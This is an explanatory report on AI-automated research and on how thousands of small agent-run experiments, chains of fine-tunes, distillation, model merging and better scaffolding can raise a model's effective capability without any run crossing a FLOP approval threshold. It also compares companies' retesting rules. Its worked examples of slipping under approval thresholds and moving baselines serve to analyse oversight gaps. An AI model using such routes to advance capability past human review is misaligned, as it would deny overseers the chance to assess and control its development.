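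Speedups directly affect the number of runs. If an experiment that took 52 minutes now takes one, the same chip can run 52 experiments in the time it used to take for one, but people have no more time than before to read the results.

### Counting agents, hours and runs

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs by two agents, Codex and Claude Code, over two weeks. The company entered them in a public contest to train a small model of 124 million parameters in as few steps as possible. The data and model architecture were fixed, and the agents could change only the optimizer and related settings. The runs used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost $28,000 at $2 per chip-hour, or less than $3 a run.

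The best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. People intervened about 100 times, or once per 100 runs, mostly just to check what an agent was doing. The other times, they restarted an agent, enforced the contest rules or got an agent to stop fixating on one method.

METR (2026) considers public contests useful evidence on how much agents can accelerate AI research because they let researchers compare agents with people over time. Contests also leave records that outsiders can count, such as the logs Prime Intellect released of its 10,000 runs.

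Anthropic has published one hint about the scale inside a frontier company. It describes Claude debugging a routine upgrade that had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. That figure isn't a count of experiments, because a job can be one part of a run or a restart of an earlier one. Anthropic also doesn't separate the jobs that agents launched from those that people launched.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. The figure later reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers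 ran at least 4 agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work, so one agent running day and night completes three agent-workdays every 24 hours. The 5.7 figure therefore equals about two agents running nonstop per researcher.

The number of agents and the hours they work don't determine how many training runs they start. In eight hours, AutoResearch would start about 96 runs, an agent doing two-hour fine-tunes one after another would start four, and an agent fixing infrastructure might start none. A single idea can also involve several runs. One method in the nine-agent study trained the student with 16 different seeds and combined the results, so it would be one entry in a log of ideas but at least 16 in a log of runs.

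OpenAI tracks experiments per active experimenter, which is closer to the number of runs. In its September post, it said this figure had risen through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It linked the rise to the use of coding agents, but added that its available compute had also grown significantly. This is a per-person trend, so it doesn't give a company-wide total without the number of experimenters. It also doesn't separate runs that an agent chose from runs that a researcher asked for.

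Agents still often need a person's help to start a training run. In a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involve launching them. People step in because the agent makes mistakes, and no rule requires them to. As agents get better at launching runs, people will see fewer runs unless the company gives them another reason to look.

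### Experiments compared with final runs

If experiments use only a small share of a company's compute, a rule for large runs covers most of the compute even though it misses most of the runs. That share varies greatly with scale. In Karpathy's project, one full training run with the improved recipe takes 1.80 hours on eight chips, or about 14 chip-hours. The two-day search occupied at least one chip for about 48 hours, so it used at least three times as much compute as the run it was meant to improve. At the frontier, experiments can use far less compute than the large run, as with the 500 small runs that used 1% of a large run's compute. But companies also run much larger experiments, and repeat the ones that fail.

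OpenAI's September post gives some evidence from inside a frontier company, though it covers only RL and sorts compute by model rather than by purpose. In the week after the 7 August restrictions on Astra, the compute allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the compute allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages are enough to work out the rough division between the two groups. If A is the compute that Astra-class models had before the restriction and O is what the others had, then:

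0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

O is then about 2.9 times A. The most capable class of model used about a quarter of the compute in these RL workloads before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards. The month was unusual because OpenAI had already cut back RL training after the Hugging Face incident. The Astra share also includes experiments, and most of the Astra-class RL compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements, so the final run's share was even smaller.

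OpenAI's researchers moved most of the compute they could no longer use on Astra to other work, and total use hardly changed. Restricting one class of model may therefore increase the number of experiments on others, including the smaller models that get less attention from senior reviewers.

### What agents do badly when they choose experiments

Prime Intellect found that its agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods but poor at inventing new ones. In one phase, the company required every idea to be new, and none of the many ideas the agents proposed improved on the baseline. Human contestants overtook the agents' best results between sessions, and the agents regained the lead partly by building on the contestants' methods. The agents did not reliably check for new methods from contestants during a session, and Claude found one of the most useful only because someone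 had restarted the agent.

The agents also drew conclusions too early. When they tested a new optimizer, they didn't always adjust basic settings such as the learning rate to suit it, so a good method could lose to a worse one that already had suitable settings. Codex sometimes stopped a run before the learning rate had come down at the end of its schedule, when much of the improvement may still come. Both agents kept adding components, and only about 5% of the runs were attempts to simplify by removing some. One thorough round of these attempts improved Claude's record by about 20 steps, because some of the components it had added were making results worse.

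Agents also tend to propose the same few ideas. In Anthropic's August work, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear) used one published technique. A thousand such experiments can therefore test fewer distinct ideas than one would expect. People can partly correct for this by assigning agents different starting points, as Wen and colleagues did, but then a person is again choosing the research directions.

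Anthropic argues that running many experiments that each use little compute may make up for weaker judgement, since an agent that tries everything will eventually try the good idea. The nine-agent result supports this for problems that can be scored quickly and reliably. The argument is much weaker when each experiment uses a lot of compute or the score is easy to cheat. TechRadar's account of OpenAI's November findings, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, lists research judgement and experiment planning among the remaining weaknesses. It also reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

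AI models appear to be getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models to suggest a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The suggestion from Anthropic's best model was rated better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The result doesn't show that the models choose better than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. With 129 cases, the 64% also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

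OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the important ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Researchers in post-training and safety attributed all the main ideas to people. Those in pretraining said they had developed some with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another pretraining researcher believed he was still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

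## How can small improvements to the training recipe add up to a large gain?

An automated researcher keeps only a few percent of the changes it tries, and most of the changes it keeps help very little. But the company combines them in one recipe, so its next large run benefits from all of them. With enough of these changes, a model can be much more capable than people would expect from its FLOP count, even if nobody started an unusually large run.

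### Effective compute

The efficiency multiplier of a new recipe is the number of times less compute it needs to reach the same performance as an older one, which serves as the reference. Effective compute uses the multiplier to convert a run into the amount of compute that the reference recipe would have needed:

effective compute = FLOP × efficiency multiplier

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a multiplier of 2 should perform like a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the reference recipe.

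Independent gains multiply, because each one saves a share of the compute that remains after the others. Suppose the old recipe needs C FLOP to reach a certain loss. A better learning-rate schedule with a multiplier of 1.01 reaches it with C / 1.01. If a better data filter has the same multiplier and works equally well alongside the new schedule, the two together need C / 1.01². After n such changes:

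efficiency multiplier = 1.01ⁿ

With ten changes, the multiplier is 1.105, hardly more than the 1.10 that addition would give. With 100 changes, it is about 2.7, while addition would give 2.

### An invented example

Suppose a company requires human approval for any run of 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Its agents run 2,000 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each, which is a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Together the experiments use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 100 running at a time on 6,400 chips, they take about nine days and cost about $2.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. The company adopts 100 of the changes, each worth 1%.

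The new recipe has a multiplier of about 2.7. The company then uses it to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold, and the model performs like one trained with 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old recipe. The company doesn't need approval for this run, although it would have needed approval for a run that used 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The experiments and the final run together use only 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, so adding up all the compute doesn't help here. That precaution guards against a company that splits a large job into small ones, but this company has learned to use its compute better.

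The final run's effective compute depends on how many of the gains hold up at its scale. If only 50 do, the multiplier is 1.64 and the effective compute is 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ line. Reaching the line takes 70. With only 50, the company could still reach it by training somewhat longer. A run of 6.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, while total compute, including the experiments, would be only 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A smaller multiplier therefore narrows the range of powerful runs that need no approval, but some remain as long as the multiplier is above 1.

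Karpathy's nanochat project provides a rough check on these numbers. The 20 changes his agent kept after 700 experiments cut the training time by 11%, a multiplier of 1.12, or about 0.6% per change. At that rate, 2,000 experiments would produce 57 useful changes and a multiplier of about 1.4, so the invented example is generous. A large company's recipe has probably had more attention than nanochat's, which leaves fewer easy gains, but a company can run many more than 2,000 experiments.

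### Overlap and luck

The calculation assumes that the gains are independent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on well-known improvements to language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the way the model keeps track of word order. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. They then compared the individual gains with the gain from all the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network.

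The individual gains multiply to a predicted combined gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The measured gain is about two-thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale, where independent gains add up. If the 100 changes in the example overlapped to the same degree, their multiplier would fall from 2.7 to 1.95 and the run's effective compute would be 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.

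The gains from a hundred minor changes to unrelated parts of a recipe could overlap less than the gains from a few major ones. They could also overlap more, since agents tend to propose the same few ideas. A company can measure the overlap at small scale with just two runs, one with all the changes and one with none.

Luck is harder to deal with, because a 1% gain in efficiency barely changes the loss. On the loss curve used earlier to forecast a large run, a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP has a loss of 2.50, and a 1% gain lowers it by about 0.001. Changing only the random seed may well change the loss by more than that.

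Suppose the random error in each comparison has a standard deviation equivalent to 0.5% of the compute. If none of the 2,000 changes had any effect, about 45 would still appear to be worth 1% or more. In practice some changes help and others hurt, and if their true effects follow a bell curve around zero and vary as much as the errors do, then on average half of any measured gain is luck. The 100 changes that seemed to be worth 1% each are really worth about 0.5% each, and their combined multiplier is 1.65.

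The agents can correct the estimate by repeating the most promising experiments. Testing 100 apparent winners ten more times each takes 1,000 runs and another 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total in the example to 8 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. The repeats rule out most of the worthless changes and show that the rest have smaller gains than they first seemed to. A company that skips the repeats will expect too much of its next model, which is an expensive mistake but a fairly safe one from an approver's point of view.

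### Do the gains hold at a larger scale?

The experiments in the example use 10²¹ FLOP each and the final run uses 5,000 times as much, so the company needs gains that survive a very large change of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C). If the old recipe reaches some performance with C FLOP, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is A × C^(−α) under the old recipe and A′ × C^(−α′) under the new one. Then:

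f(C) = (A / A′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents α and α′ are equal, the second factor is 1 and the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, its advantage grows with compute. If it has the smaller exponent, the advantage shrinks and eventually becomes a disadvantage.

To find out which case applies, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models at a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with four improvements made since 2017 reversed, and an LSTM. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters.

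The modern and retro Transformers had almost the same exponent, so the four improvements helped the largest models about as much as the smallest. The choice of optimizer also made a roughly constant difference. The LSTM fell further behind as the target got harder, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the compute developers used in 2017, the extrapolated gap was about 77 times.

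This supports the invented example in one respect, because ordinary adjustments to a Transformer seem to keep their value as models grow. But the largest model in the study was more than 10,000 times smaller than the 400-billion-parameter model described at the start, and a gain that stays constant across the tested sizes could still fade in larger models.

Small experiments can mislead, as one well-known mistake shows. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that this rule gave too little to data. Their own rule, now named after their model, Chinchilla, is to increase both equally. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's test models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two rules perform similarly in the range that Kaplan tested and diverge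 only at larger scales. An agent comparing the rules in small runs might have seen no difference and discarded the better one.

Small experiments can also favor the wrong architecture. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that LSTMs and other older designs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale. An agent that keeps whichever design performs best in a short run could therefore lead a company away from the design it needs for a long one, unless the agent repeats the test at several scales.

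The history of the field also gives some reason to doubt that small changes matter much. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM at 2023 levels of compute. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Everything else they counted comes to a factor of about 2.6, roughly what the agents in the invented example achieve in nine days.

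That comparison somewhat understates what small changes contribute. Because the published estimates are too uncertain, the reconstruction leaves out data selection, which might give a gain of up to 3 times, and better tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), which might give a gain of perhaps 1.7 times. It also covers only published methods, and companies keep many of their adjustments secret. Still, it suggests that a company able to run 2,000 experiments might gain more from finding one idea that improves with scale than from finding a hundred that each give a 1% improvement.

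### How fast does efficiency grow each year?

The most widely cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al.), which analysed hundreds of models and concluded that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's 2025 objection that the models with better methods also tended to use more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold.

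Spread evenly over the eleven years, the competing figures give these rates:

| Estimate | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 22,000 times | 2.5 times |
| The same estimate with Whitfill's correction | About 2,200 times | 2.0 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the largest scale of each period | 3,360 times | 2.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale | Under 100 times | Under about 1.5 times |

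The 2.7 multiplier in the invented example equals about thirteen months of progress at the fastest of these rates and well over two years at the slowest.

The last two rows differ because some improvements help only in large runs. Developers of notable models have increased their compute about 4.1 times a year, and this alone raises the measured efficiency of any method that improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that growing compute may explain much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas. The measured gain also depends on the reference model. Each larger Transformer looks more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM, even if nobody has changed the recipe, but the same models show no progress when compared with an earlier Transformer.

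These estimates also miss a lot of recent work because they usually measure how well a model predicts text. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) points out that a model that learns through RL to reason may become much better at mathematics or programming without predicting text any better. That pilot study instead defined effective compute by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the relative economic value of models. It asked forecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

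### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimates in the table end in 2023, before agents did much AI research. METR has since examined whether progress at Anthropic has become faster, and published the results on 5 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the review ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staff numbers, and past data on the efficiency of pretraining and RL, according to a list that thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes from the report. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

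METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because the estimate also depends on METR's choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

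This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as a correct answer. METR could also have overestimated the change if Anthropic's models were too closely adapted to the benchmarks, or if the company's earlier progress was unusually slow. Slow earlier progress would help explain why the estimate falls when METR adds other companies' models.

METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but EconoTimes reported that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these estimates little weight because the employees had not thought about them for long. If the estimates were accurate, it would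 be hard to explain why overall progress had only doubled, unless something other than staff time was limiting it.

METR was much firmer about training compute, writing that it was "confident" that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic may have kept increasing its training compute, but in METR's view any increase cannot explain why the models began to improve faster.

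### Were small experiments responsible?

If training compute didn't cause the change, Anthropic must have found ways to get more from that compute, perhaps through better architectures, data, RL tasks or use of its chips. Such improvements could come from thousands of small experiments or from a few large ideas, and METR published nothing that distinguishes between the two.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the complete report might not settle how much of the gain came from small experiments.

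The assessment also isn't evidence that automated researchers did most of the work. A researcher who designs ten good experiments with an agent's help may contribute more than an agent that launches a thousand on its own. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly sped up research by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

An earlier acceleration shows how hard it is to identify the cause of faster progress from benchmark scores alone. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models, after an initial jump in performance. But within the same few months, developers began to train with more RL and to use more compute for answering questions, so the scores cannot show how much each change contributed. One of Epoch AI's four measures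 showed no acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit and the compute used for experiments too little. He uses a simple model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of people and AI, and R&D compute is the compute used to test their ideas. If only labour increased, a company would need about 3.5 times as much of it to double the pace of progress. If R&D compute grows at the same rate as labour, both need only double, and compute accounts for 45% of the increase in pace on a logarithmic scale.

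Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute, since they would otherwise have more ideas than they could test. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding on training compute doesn't contradict him, because METR distinguished training compute from experiment compute elsewhere in its report. His argument depends on the chosen model and on how much Anthropic expanded its R&D compute, which outsiders can't check. AI also arguably deserves part of the credit for the extra compute if Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive.

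The disagreement matters for approval. If progress comes from experiments that need a lot of compute, a company can slow those experiments by limiting compute, even if nobody reviews individual runs, but the limit achieves less if better ideas from AI matter more. METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

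### Does approval of the large run still catch the gain?

One could reasonably object that small improvements to the recipe are no cause for worry, because a recipe is only code, data and settings and does nothing until somebody trains a model with it. If the gains matter only once a large run uses them, people can let agents experiment freely and examine the large run instead.

Requiring approval for runs above a compute threshold works fairly well as long as companies use the savings from a better recipe to build more capable models. A company that plans a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is unlikely to shrink it because the recipe has improved. The run stays far above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the people who approve it can ask what has changed since the last one.

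A FLOP threshold for approval works less well for runs near the threshold, because a better recipe improves the model without raising the run's FLOP count. In the invented example, the company would have needed approval for the final run if it had used the old recipe and enough compute to reach the same performance. With the new recipe, it doesn't need approval. A fixed threshold also becomes weaker over time. If efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 4 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.6 × 10²⁴ the year after.

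Even above the threshold, an approver may not notice how much the recipe has improved. The earlier forecast for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP was a loss of 1.85. A multiplier of 2.7 lowers that forecast to 1.83, and few people would guess from a difference of 0.02 that the run is equivalent to one nearly three times as large.

A company could base its threshold on effective compute instead. It would have to choose a reference recipe and keep it fixed, because changing the reference can move the same run across the threshold. It would also have to estimate the multiplier at the scale of the planned run, where testing the reference recipe would be very expensive. The estimate would usually come from the team that wants to start the run, and if a high estimate means more review, that team has a reason to prefer a low one.

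A threshold based on measured capability avoids these problems, because the test gives the same result whether a model's ability came from more compute or a better recipe. Like OpenAI's Critical threshold, it can't block a pretraining run at the start, but it can apply before an RL run, or stop any run partway if the company tests checkpoints.

Capability thresholds depend on good measurements, which are becoming harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reached that conclusion from METR's tests of public models. Public models also lag behind those companies use internally. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

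A company and an outside reviewer can disagree about a measurement, as happened with Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration overall. METR published its review almost four months after 15 July, by which time Anthropic had trained newer models.

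How the capability is defined also matters. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A threshold that applies only at full automation would not have required a decision at Anthropic in October 2026, even if the company's progress had doubled.

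Some improvements can also reach users much sooner than the objection assumes. A company can apply them by continuing to train a model it already has, without waiting for a new large run.

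## Can a model become more capable through a chain of small runs?

A company can start each training run from the checkpoint saved in the previous run. Gains then build up in the weights even though each run is small, so an approver learns little from the size of the latest run.

### Training on from the latest checkpoint

The order of small runs matters because an RL run can only reward what the model already does some of the time. If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 0.1% of attempts, only 1.6% of 16-attempt batches will contain a success, and most of the run will teach the model nothing. A small fine-tune on worked solutions might raise the success rate to 5%, and then 56% of batches would contain at least one success for the RL run to reward.

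The Chinese company DeepSeek has published how much RL improved an existing model and how much compute it took. The company started from its pretrained model, V3-Base, and rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The RL run took about 101,000 chip-hours, or 3.6% of the roughly 2.79 million used to train V3.

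The resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed languages in its reasoning, which was hard to read. DeepSeek built the version it released, R1, through a chain of four stages: a small fine-tune, an RL run, a fine-tune on about 800,000 examples and a second RL run. All this work, including R1-Zero and data preparation, took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.3% of what V3 took.

For the third stage, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on examples that came mostly from the second-stage model. The gain therefore passed from one checkpoint to another as data, so anyone who traced only the final model's weights would have missed an RL run that shaped it.

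RL works best where a program can score the answers. Researchers disagree about how much new ability it creates. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that starting models solved at least as many problems as RL-trained ones when both were allowed hundreds of attempts at each problem. This suggests that RL mainly made the models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for much longer and found some tasks that the trained model could do but the starting model failed at every attempt. The dispute matters less for safety than it might seem, because a model that breaks into a server on most attempts is more dangerous than one that manages it once in 200, even if both have the ability in some sense.

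### Training on another model's outputs

A model can also learn from text that another model has written, which is called distillation. A strong model, the teacher, writes solutions with its reasoning, and the student trains to predict them token by token. The student gets a correction at every token, while a model in an RL run may get one score for an attempt thousands of tokens long, so distillation needs very little compute when a good teacher is available.

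In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with solutions from one of Google's Gemini models and picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on those 1,000 solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost $14 at the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours and did not work much better.

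At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 7 chip-hours are about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used in one of the 1-billion-parameter experiments described earlier. The improvement on AIME 2024 is large, from 8 correct answers to 15, but the test has only 30 problems, so the measurement is imprecise. The starting model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the same 1,000 examples would have done much less for a model that hadn't.

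Distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task, so it usually spreads ability from one model to another without extending what the best model can do. There are exceptions. The nine-agent study described earlier looked for ways to make a student outperform a weaker teacher, and a model can teach itself if a program discards its wrong answers. Without such a filter, mistakes accumulate. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each model on text generated by the previous one. The later models first lost the rarer kinds of text and eventually produced nonsense.

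### Merging separately trained copies

Suppose a company fine-tunes one copy of a model on Japanese text and another on mathematics. It can combine the two without training again, by adding up what each fine-tune changed:

merged weights = original + a × (copy 1 − original) + b × (copy 2 − original)

The numbers a and b set how strongly each fine-tune counts. Finding good values takes trial and error, and the values can differ between layers of the model.

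Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), at the Japanese company Sakana AI, automated that search in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*. They combined a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, each with 7 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems in Japanese, the Japanese model solved about 10% and the better mathematics model solved 30%. The best merged model of the same size solved about 52%.

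The search uses compute to test candidates, not to train them. Testing 1,000 merged models on 1,000 problems each, with answers of 300 tokens, would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than half the compute of the small fine-tune in *s1*. A company that requires approval only for training jobs would not review the search.

Merging normally works only if the copies come from the same original model, as Sakana's three models did, because otherwise the weights at the same position have unrelated functions. The fine-tunes can also interfere with each other, and merging combines abilities that some copy already has. Even so, a company can divide a large training job among several agents, each training a copy on a different skill, and then merge the copies. No single run then reflects everything the final model has learned.

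### More capability with no training run

A model can do more with better software around it, even if its weights stay the same. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo commands for searching, editing and testing code. With these commands, the model solved 12.5% of the real programming problems in a benchmark, compared with 1.3% when it received the relevant files and had to write a fix in one go.

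Longer reasoning can help too. Muennighoff and colleagues made their fine-tuned model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its AIME score rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems. Such gains level off, and the company pays for the extra tokens each time someone uses the model.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues compared such methods and fine-tuning by estimating how much more training compute would have brought the same improvement. Most of the methods gave a larger gain on the relevant benchmark than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some beat a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures apply to particular tasks, so a model with better tools won't necessarily match one trained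 with five times the compute at everything.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives an example of how a company could respond to a gain of this kind. In its hypothetical scenario, a team discovers a much more effective way to prompt models and therefore forecasts that a model still in training will reach Critical cybersecurity capability within six months. OpenAI then stops training until it has safeguards in place. Because the gain comes from prompting, an approval rule that applied only to new training runs would not have caught it.

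### Which earlier model is the baseline?

A company can set a rule that it will retest a model after a certain increase in capability, but when the rule applies depends on which earlier model the company uses for comparison. For example, a full assessment might be due at a fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model goes through four small runs that each multiply its effective compute by 1.5, the total increase is about fivefold. The assessment is then due if the company compares the model with the version before all four runs, but not if it compares each version only with the one just before it.

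| After run | Compared with the last fully assessed model | Compared with the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 3.38 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 5.06 times | 1.5 times |

The fourth run triggers an assessment if the company keeps the last fully assessed model as its baseline, but no run ever does if the baseline moves forward after each one. The difference is greater with smaller steps. At 1.1 times per run, it takes 15 runs to pass a factor of 4, and each looks trivial compared with the one before.

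Even with a fixed baseline, the company learns that the model has passed the line only when it is already at 5.06. It could avoid this by estimating the gain before each run and assessing the model after the third. But errors in the estimates multiply along the chain. If each gain estimated at a factor of 1.5 is really 1.65, the total after four runs is 7.4 instead of 5.06.

A quick check between runs should not reset the baseline. Otherwise a company could run a few automated tests after each fine-tune, see nothing alarming, and compare the next version only with the one it just tested. The baseline also should not be set by tracing the weights alone, because a distilled model may start from a weak model's weights but get its ability from a strong one, and a merged model combines weights from several models.

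One solution is to compare each new version with the most capable model that has had a full assessment, even if the new version wasn't trained from that model. A weaker model can then improve a great deal without triggering another full assessment, which is reasonable if the company already has safeguards for the stronger model and applies them to both. But a model can be weaker overall and still better at, say, finding security flaws, so the company has to compare each dangerous ability separately.

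### Company rules for accumulated gains

In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published numerical rules for when to test a model again. None of these versions is still in force. The rules would have worked quite differently on the chain above.

| Rule | What triggers new tests | Baseline | Effect on four gains of 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 draft | More than 2 times the effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Not stated | Tests after the second gain, or never |
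| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Not stated | Tests only when three months have passed |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training gains | The last comprehensively assessed model | Tests after the fourth gain, or after six months if that comes first |

The doubling in OpenAI's draft was only one example of a broader promise to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". On a generous reading, that promise covers a chain of small runs whatever the baseline, but the company decides what counts as trivial. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi quotes a summary in which OpenAI spoke of tests at every doubling "during training runs". That wording fits one long run with several checkpoints better than a series of short runs.

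Anthropic's rule was the most complete of the three because it named a baseline and added a time limit. The company used a time limit for post-training gains because it had no good way to convert them into effective compute. Its first policy, from 2023, set the limit at three months, and Anthropic later doubled it to six to avoid rushed tests. The limit works even if nobody can measure the individual gains, which helps when agents produce many of them. But six months is a long time if progress speeds up. If a model's capability grew by a factor of 1.5 each month, it would be 11 times ahead of its baseline when the limit expired. The company would depend on the fourfold rule, and on somebody measuring the gain, to catch it earlier.

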